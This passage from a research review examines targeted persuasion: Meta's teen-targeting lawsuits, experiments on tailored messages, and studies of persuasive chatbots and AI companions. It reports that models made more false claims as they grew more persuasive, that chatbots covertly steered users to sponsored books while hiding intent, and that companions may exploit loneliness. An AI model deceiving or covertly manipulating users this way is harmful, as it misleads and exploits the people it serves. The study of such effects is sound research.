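Lawsuits over harm to young people have made more internal documents public. *NM expert details Meta's zeal to 'acquire teens' in testimony* (Swift, 2026) reports that at a trial in New Mexico in February 2026, an expert witness showed jurors documents suggesting that Meta had targeted "tweens" aged 10 to 12 and young teenagers because of their higher "lifetime value". Targeting here seems to mean attracting children as users rather than choosing ads to suit their moods.

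The New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms (DRG News, 2026). New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) issued its final judgment in August. Meta had to pay $567 million, and the judge also ordered new safety measures, according to Michigan Public (2026). In a separate case in March, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman after finding Meta and Google to blame for depression and anxiety linked to her compulsive use of social media as a child.

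A larger case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Four states are leading it for a coalition of 29, with claims under consumer protection and children's privacy laws. The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* reports that the states' lawyer showed the court an internal study of how long users of different ages stay. The jury's verdict is only advisory, and the judge decides whether Meta is liable.

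The states accuse Meta of preying on the vulnerability of young brains, according to the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). That vulnerability comes from being young, so Meta could exploit it without inferring anything about a particular child. The New Mexico verdict is a reason to be sceptical of Meta's assurances about young users, but it does not establish that advertisers could pay to reach teenagers based on their mood.

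### What advertisers can use to target teenagers

Since the Australian document leaked, Meta has restricted how advertisers can target teenagers. In 2021 it stopped them from targeting under-18s by their interests or their activity on other apps and websites, which left age, gender and location. In February 2023 it removed gender. Meta also said teenagers' activity on its apps, such as the pages they follow, would no longer affect which ads they see.

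If Meta applies these rules as described, an advertiser can no longer use Likes to reach introverted 16-year-olds, and a deleted selfie should not affect the ads a girl sees. The rules do not protect teenagers who have successfully claimed to be adults. They also leave room for targeting based on the weekly pattern in the Australian document, because an advertiser who believes that 16-year-olds feel least confident from Monday to Thursday can still target them by age on those days.

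## Controlled experiments with tailored written messages

To test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive, researchers randomly assign people a message that does or doesn't fit them and measure their responses. In most of these experiments, participants report their own traits or politics and see the message directly, which largely avoids the errors in inferring traits and delivering messages that weaken real campaigns.

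### The average effect of matching

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 such experiments, with 206,482 participants in total. The messages were matched to people's motives, which include goals, needs, values and some personality traits. For example, a charity looking for volunteers might tell sociable people about the contacts they would make and altruistic people about the good they would do.

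The correlation between getting the matching message and responding favourably was 0.20 on average. That is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a typical reader of a matching message responded more favourably than about 66% of the people who read the comparison message. Reviews of messages tailored to people's age or health beliefs have mostly found correlations of 0.10 or less.

Some of the 702 experiments required no knowledge of the individual. Researchers advertised chocolate by its taste and yoghurt by its nutritional value, or used a task to put people in a certain frame of mind and then matched the message to it. The average effect was 0.17 when researchers measured people's motives and matched the message to them, and 0.14 when they guessed motives from membership of a group, such as a nationality. The difference could be due to chance.

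The results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.20 to above 0.50. A sender who tries matching for the first time therefore has a real chance of making the message less persuasive.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign that journals had published the successes and left out the failures. Dissertations reported effects much like those in journal articles, and 152 checks for various kinds of bias pointed in no consistent direction. But in the many experiments that test whether each of two messages works better with the audience it was written for, a large share of the results only just reached statistical significance. This can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the one that works. This test also bears most directly on psychological targeting, so the true average may be somewhat below 0.20.

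About 86% of the effects were on attitudes or intentions measured the day people saw the message, and nearly two thirds of the experiments used students. This helps explain why the results differ from those of the 2025 review of 41 studies, which found negligible effects on behaviour and also accounted for errors in inferring personality.

### The choice of comparison message

The effect varied with what the comparison group read. The average correlation was 0.30 when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives, 0.19 when it was unrelated to them, and 0.17 when it was a generic message for everyone. Only the last figure measures the gain from personalising a message instead of sending everyone the same one. However, these averages come from different experiments on different topics, so the comparison message may not be the only reason they differ.

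In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) made the comparison in a single experiment. They recruited 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and showed each person one of three ads for an invented organisation that aimed to reduce crime. The liberal ad promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative one promised neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral one promised meetings with community leaders. The table shows how people's attitudes to the organisation differed from those of similar people who saw the neutral ad. The figures are in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's regression results.

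| Reader | Liberal ad | Conservative ad |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | +0.23 | −1.33 |
| Moderate | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Strongly conservative | −0.77 | +0.35 |

Ads that matched a reader's politics improved attitudes a little, while mismatched ads worsened them a lot. Among moderates, both political ads did worse than the neutral one. Showing the liberal ad to everyone left of centre and the conservative ad to everyone right of centre would have produced about the same average attitudes as showing everyone the neutral ad. The ads described the organisation's goals in openly political terms, so a mismatch probably did more harm than an ad written for the wrong personality type would.

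Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made a similar comparison with messages written by AI. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument on the spot supporting one of four policy positions. Some people read an argument tailored to one to nine of their own characteristics. Others read one tailored to a person unlike them, or one written without any information about the reader. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message raised support compared with the control group.

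| Issue | Reader's own profile | No profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On NATO, the message written without a profile did better than messages written for the right profile, which in turn beat messages written for the wrong one by almost 5 points. An experiment that compared only right and wrong profiles would have made microtargeting look successful.

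The untailored messages also did best on average, although their lead over the correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the personalisation gain of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that tailoring made messages less persuasive, but it makes an average gain of more than one point unlikely for this model and these instructions. Hackenburg and Margetts call the untailored text the "best message", but they had not tested it against other untailored texts. A campaign that tested several and used the most persuasive one might have done better than 6.2 points.

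*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* is more favourable to tailoring. It reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, who filled in questionnaires about their personality or values. Most of the experiments compared messages written for different traits. In one, people saw two iPhone ads by GPT-3 side by side, one written for extraverts and one for introverts, and marked on a scale which they found more effective. Twenty of the 33 tests of matching were statistically significant. Openness and extraversion gave the most consistent results, while ads matched to agreeableness never worked. Most of these tests had no generic message for comparison.

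The last of the seven experiments did include a generic message. The researchers had measured the personalities of 297 people at least six months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers to suit each person's most extreme trait. People who first saw a tailored ad for Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. The differences for the trainers were smaller and could be due to chance.

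The Rome result is evidence that personalisation makes ads more effective, but the tailored ads may also have been better ads, whoever read them. The three printed in the paper are all noticeably longer than the generic one. The researchers could have tested whether the tailored ads were simply better by showing some people an ad tailored to somebody else, but they did not.

### Ratings, opinions and money

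Hackenburg and Margetts had people read a message and then measured their opinions. Many other researchers ask people how persuasive they find a message, which is easier but less informative, because someone can admire an ad without changing their mind.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* relies on such ratings of ten political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored how strongly each ad would appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, of 440 and about 800 people, participants rated the ads from 1 to 5 and took an openness test. Ratings fell by only 0.07 or 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the ad's.

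The researchers then had AI models rewrite existing ads in two versions, for people high and low in openness. The matching effect shrank to 0.03 with ChatGPT and 0.01 with GPT-3, and the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. One likely reason is that the original ads differed in their politics as well as their style. People high in openness tend to be more liberal, so some of the larger effect may have come from readers who agreed with the ad. Rewriting an ad keeps its political content roughly the same, so 0.03 is the fairer estimate of what matching by personality adds. In later studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched ads (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

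The researchers defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. At that correlation, ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. In one of the ChatGPT experiments, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one politician's speech about climate change. They rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

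Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether people would donate real money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with the opposite profile.

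In the first experiment, posts written for the opposite profile raised the least, and correctly personalised posts did no better than generic ones. In the second, correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1%, and posts for the opposite profile 11.0%, so wrong personalisation did practically no worse than none. Most real errors are less severe than reversing the whole profile, since a charity that gets someone's age wrong may still be right about their religion.

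In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though personalised posts raised more money overall. Ratings can therefore miss an effect on behaviour as well as exaggerate one. But the gain was only about a quarter of a cent per post, and the six charities were competing for the same ten cents, so personalisation may have moved money between charities without increasing the total.

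### Personality, demographics and party

Some of the disagreement is about what to tailor a message to. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the ChatGPT experiments, argued that it was no surprise that political profiles didn't make GPT-4's messages more persuasive, because simple demographic facts reveal too little about a person's psychology. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and sex strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but can't readily get personality scores.

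The donation study supports them to some extent, since its personalised posts used only demographics, politics and religiosity and still raised more in one of the two experiments. Personality has also been an unreliable basis for tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people one-line phone ads written for readers high in openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated it 3.71. But neurotic people were if anything less inclined to buy after reading the ad meant for them, perhaps because an ad that plays on someone's worries may put them off the product.

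Even the openness result is uncertain, because it compares different people's reactions to the same ad. People high in openness may simply like new phones more. When participants later chose among four ads, the two written for openness received 58% of the choices. An advertiser who knew nothing about anyone's personality could therefore have done well by showing everyone an openness ad.

Both sides of the dispute over GPT-4 accept that the model may not have tailored its messages enough. Readers barely noticed the tailoring. Those who got a message written for their own profile were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of an untailored message to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to them. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have relied on stereotypes, such as a single idea of what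 Democrats believe.

GPT-4 wrote those messages in July 2023. Newer models may be better at using a profile, but they are also better at writing for everyone. In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues showed 800 people pairs of phone ads, one made by humans and one by newer AI models. The ads weren't tailored to the viewer and used general techniques such as expert endorsement or evidence of popularity. People preferred the AI ad 59.1% of the time. Better models could therefore make persuasion stronger without increasing the gain from personalisation. Conversation might be more persuasive than a fixed text, but Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

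A sender can tailor messages without writing new ones. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and colleagues took a set of existing messages and chose the one that worked best for each group. This avoids sending a group a weaker message just because someone wrote it for them. It can still go wrong if the sender tests each message on too few people and mistakes chance differences for real ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts call that study the most extensive evaluation up to then. They report that its targeting by demographic and political characteristics had a significant advantage over untargeted strategies, but only on some issues. This would be expected if groups usually respond to political messages in similar ways.

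These experiments also relied mainly on what people had reported about themselves. A campaign that had to infer the profiles, and got them right for 63% of people, would have averaged about 4.2 points with GPT-4's tailored messages instead of 4.8, even further below the 6.2 points for the untailored ones.

### Small effects and large audiences

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* argues that its effects, though small, could decide elections. In a simulation based on the results, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded another 2,490 people per 100,000. Many elections are closer than that. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of the scale. Some of them may have already supported the party, and others may have liked the ad without changing their vote. A perfect match would also require knowing everyone's exact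 openness and having an ad for every level of it.

The general argument does not depend on that simulation. Suppose a campaign reaches 4 million voters, and a tailored message wins over 0.5% more of them than the best untailored message would. That is 20,000 more supporters, enough to decide a close race. But if the untailored message would win over 5%, it would add 200,000 supporters. A large audience multiplies both effects equally, so its size is no reason to worry more about tailoring than about persuasion in general.

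Some of the extra supporters may also return to their earlier views before election day. If four fifths of the 20,000 do, 4,000 remain. The other party can tailor its messages too. If its messages are equally effective but reach half as many voters, it gains 2,000 supporters who remain on election day, and the first party's net advantage falls to 2,000.

The advantage of matching may fade over time. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found much smaller effects in experiments that measured results after a longer delay, but many of those experiments tried to get people to stop smoking, which is hard with any message. Only two studies in the review measured attitudes between one and six months later, and none did so after six months, so how quickly the advantage fades is largely unknown.

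Fading matters less when people can act at once, such as by buying something or donating, or when the sender can repeat the message until the day of the decision. Competition offers little protection if one side has far better data or a much larger budget, and none if nobody is making the opposite case, as often happens with a fraudulent investment offer.

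## Controlled experiments with persuasive chatbots

A chatbot can adapt to someone by using a profile supplied before the conversation or by responding to what the person types. People arguing with a chatbot will usually say what they doubt, which the writer of a fixed message has to guess. Most experiments on personalisation have varied only the profile. They have generally found that a conversation with a good model is persuasive and that the profile adds little, with one well-known exception.

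### Debating GPT-4

The exception is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 900 people in the United States who took part in ten-minute online debates. Each debate was about one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The researchers assigned sides at random, so some people defended positions they did not hold. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

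Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
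| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure therefore compares GPT-4 with a profile to a human without one. It combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the profile. The figure is also a rise in the odds of agreement, so if 40% of people agreed after debating a human, about 55% would agree after debating personalised GPT-4, an increase of 15 percentage points. The paper also reports that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, but this excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

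The first two rows show the gain from personalisation. The odds were about 49% higher with the profile than without it (1.812 divided by 1.219). Salvi and colleagues report a P value of 0.04, so the plausible range for the gain starts just above zero. They write that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the unpersonalised version, which is too confident for a comparison between two groups of about 150 people.

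Later papers have attributed the whole 81.2% to personalisation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the comparison correctly in their introduction. But when calculating their sample size, they call the 81.2% an increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization" and convert it into an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The same formula converts the 49% into about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect.

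People in the other three conditions tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend. On the five-point scale, personalised GPT-4 did 0.36 points better than a human opponent without the participant's profile, but part of that gap comes from participants moving away from the human opponent's position.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the profiles. Its writing style was much the same with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different issues to raise. They had told it to write only one or two sentences per stage. Choosing the right points may matter more when a debater can make only a few, which might explain why a profile helped more here than in later experiments with longer replies.

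### Customised messages and conversations

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing views in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message customised with the person's demographic and political details
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
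- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds

The researchers expected each method to be more persuasive than the one before. Instead, the first three had similar effects, and the interview often did worst and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The experiments could detect differences of about 2 points between methods, so a large gain from customisation is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

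The model also received the person's details in the direct conversation, so the experiments did not include a conversation without a profile. They test the effects of customising single messages and of adding conversation to a profile.

Another result suggests that GPT-4 used the profiles more to change its presentation than to find different arguments. Argyle and colleagues had a second model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries of the generic and customised texts overlapped heavily. The researchers welcomed this because it meant that the quality of the arguments did not differ between conditions. But if a profile is useful mainly for choosing the right argument, this experiment barely tested its value.

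### Personalisation compared with training and prompting

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

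The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. In the first, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and by facts such as age, education and party. In the third, they used the same information to choose between possible replies. Across all three, personalisation raised persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and the gain never exceeded 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that.

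The researchers compared this with changes that required no information about the person.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 pp |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 pp |
| Choosing open models' replies with a reward model | 2.32 pp |
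| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 pp |

The last two rows show effects of post-training, which is any training or tuning after a model's initial training on a large body of text. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method added only 0.63 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained heavily.

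The models made less accurate claims as they became more persuasive. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

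The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It therefore remains uncertain how much persuasiveness, if any, a chatbot would lose by being honest. Still, a company that trains a chatbot only to change minds should expect it to say more false things.

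### The number of facts

Profiles add little to the persuasiveness of these conversations. The best-supported explanation for why they persuade is that the models supply a lot of relevant information. In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The total gain from personalisation was about as large as the gain expected from one or two extra claims.

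A later set of experiments tested this by limiting how much a model could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders who had strong incentives to do well, including 56 elite debaters who competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

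The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But the restricted version was still about 70% as persuasive as the unrestricted one, so the first dozen claims seem to matter more than the next two dozen. The restriction also left the AI less room to answer objections, so having fewer claims may not explain the whole drop in persuasiveness.

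This advantage over humans is recent. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Those studies used models no newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several used GPT-3. Results varied widely across the studies, so the average does not reliably predict how persuasive a particular chatbot will be compared with a human.

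The 2026 experiments also measured real donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve.

Facts also mattered in experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI then argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Belief fell by about as much when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to persuade them, called the conversation a debate, or told the AI only to inform. But when they told the AI to persuade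 without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without weakening the effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. So a long list of facts may be unnecessary if the facts are relevant to the person's doubts.

### Answering objections as personalisation

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she won't buy a heat pump because her house is old and draughty, and the chatbot replies with results from similar houses. The reply is tailored to her, since it would be useless to someone worried about noise. But the chatbot needed only her last message to tailor it, and no information about her age, her politics or how neurotic she is.

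Any extra persuasion from such a reply counts as a personalisation gain, but not as psychological targeting, because the chatbot inferred no trait or mood. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with and without a supplied profile, and in both cases the model could read everything the person wrote during the chat. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds when the model can already respond to the person's messages. The total gain from adapting to someone could be much larger.

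Some evidence suggests that chatbots persuade better when they can respond to people. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and with GPT-4.5 the conversation was 52% more persuasive. But the conversations also contained more facts than the messages, so these comparisons don't show how much answering objections helped. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, perhaps because their conversations were shorter.

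Costello and colleagues ran a second experiment with 903 people. Some received a single message tailored to their stated reasons and could not reply. This message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on back-and-forth, but it may still depend on tailoring, because the experiment did not test an equally factual message written for believers in general.

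Chatbots seem to persuade less well when they respond to people without giving them information. The motivational interviews, which followed whatever people said but offered no new arguments, did badly. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models told to begin by drawing out people's views at length, a method called deep canvassing, did worse than models told simply to be persuasive. Most plausibly, a chatbot persuades by finding facts that answer a person's particular objection, and neither listening nor reciting facts works as well alone. Researchers could test this by giving some people a reply written for somebody else who held the same view for different reasons.

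Reward models make this distinction even harder to draw. The one in the 2025 experiments chose each reply based on the conversation so far, even when it had no profile. It may have learned which arguments suit which kinds of people without explicit trait labels, much as an ad delivery algorithm does. It may also have simply given higher scores to replies with more facts, since using it increased the number of claims.

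### Sponsored books

Commercial chatbots have a different task, because they often talk to people who already want to buy something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, April 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

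One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other participants talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three included a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and another instructed the chatbot to hide its intent.

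| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the ordinary persuading chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

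Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Persuasion added another 34 points, and the results were similar for all five models. Hiding the intent to persuade reduced that advantage by more than half, but the chatbot still persuaded far more people than placement alone, and few of them noticed. A seller worried about complaints or regulators might accept the smaller effect because fewer people would notice the persuasion.

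The labelled version reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat. The comparison is also slightly less secure because the researchers tested the two versions in separate studies, the unlabelled one in January and the labelled one in February. Most people still chose a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

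The models praised sponsored books and undersold the others, adding caveats to them or describing them in a flat sentence or two. These two ways of underselling had the strongest statistical links to people choosing a sponsored book, at about 21 and 19 percentage points. Tying the book to the person's own tastes came third, at about 12 points. The models did this 65 points more often for sponsored books than for others, using what people had said during the chat. But the models chose their own tactics, so readers who were easy to please may have prompted more personal recommendations and also been easier to persuade.

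People who had talked to a persuading chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, which seems too strong because more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most people evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, and people who do not care are easier to steer. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group.

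The sponsored books were selected at random, so the chatbot often had to promote a poor match. An advertiser that used customers' data to choose a suitable product might do better. On the other hand, nobody spent their own money, and shoppers might be harder to steer when choosing a pension or a car.

### Hidden heart-rate and pupil signals

A chatbot could also adapt to a person's state from moment to moment, which would be closer to targeting by mood than by personality. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The participants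 learned about this only after the second conversation.

Before they knew, participants rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, adaptation was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point towards that view in 53% of conversations with adaptation and 26% of those without.

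These are large differences for such a small study, but they may have little to do with the body signals. When the researchers switched off the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it. Those instructions could have changed the chatbot's style for everyone, and its style did change: about 68% of its replies contained a question when it was adapting, compared with 92% when it was not. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even if the heart-rate data were random. Giving the model another person's measurements with the same instructions would test this.

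After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have contributed to this drop. The shift in opinions did not clearly shrink. Wei and colleagues quote one participant who knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

### Strangers, short sessions and supplied profiles

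Nearly all of these participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to spend time on a survey. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so the fee was not their only reason for talking. Outside a study, however, people can close a chatbot when it starts arguing about a policy issue such as trade. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive a conversation is once it happens, but provide little evidence of how often people would have such conversations.

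Most of the sessions were also single conversations, and their effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, about 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot that someone uses every day could renew the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

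Participants supplied their own details, so the profiles were easier to obtain than real ones, which a model would have to infer. The profiles were mostly demographic and political, and none of these experiments gave a chatbot someone's Big Five scores. The experiments therefore cannot settle Teeny and Matz's objection that demographic facts provide too little information for tailoring, a view that *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also reports. A chatbot with a personality profile might do better than the personality-matched written messages did, because it could drop an approach that was failing.

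Finally, participants did not already know the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people often try to persuade friends or patients by text, and that an existing relationship can make such messages unusually effective. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2.1 points more persuasion. People with low trust still changed their minds considerably, by nearly 11 points. But the experiments measured general trust in AI, and someone can distrust AI in general while confiding in one particular chatbot.

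## Studies of companions: whether closeness increases influence

Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots that had not talked before with the people they persuaded. An AI companion may have talked to the same person every day for a year, and many writers expect that to give it more influence.

A broadband company might pay to get a man who talks to an AI companion every evening to switch provider. If he has told the companion that video calls with his daughter keep freezing, that is a better selling point than anything an advertiser could infer from his Likes. He may trust the companion's recommendation as he would a friend's. If he turns the offer down, a companion that remembers past sessions can, a week later, bring up his reason for refusing. It can also time the offer for an evening when a call has just failed. If he is afraid of losing the companion, he may agree to something he doesn't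 want.

Disclosure and memory would mainly increase the gain from personalisation, while trust and fear of loss would make any message more persuasive, personalised or not. Timing could have either effect, since a company could wait until a particular user is having a bad evening or make its pitch whenever any user says goodbye.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, worry about how companion apps make money. Many rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer, and a chatbot with psychological and behavioural data could aim emotional appeals at individual users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worry more about how models are trained. Developers reward models for replies that people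 like in short, isolated conversations, so a model may learn to exploit people's need for company even if no one intends it.

Others doubt that the effects of personalisation are as strong as people assume. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite papers that treat personalisation as a powerful influence on users, but say that experiments often find no effect. Akbulut and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and Google offers personalised assistants, but they registered their main analyses in advance. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that some effects that earlier studies attributed to personalisation may have had other causes.

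Most of the evidence concerns influence that benefits the companion's maker, such as getting a user to stay, come back or pay. It doesn't show whether a companion can get the same user to change an opinion, vote differently or buy from another company. A user who finds it very hard to delete a companion may still ignore its views on tax policy.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

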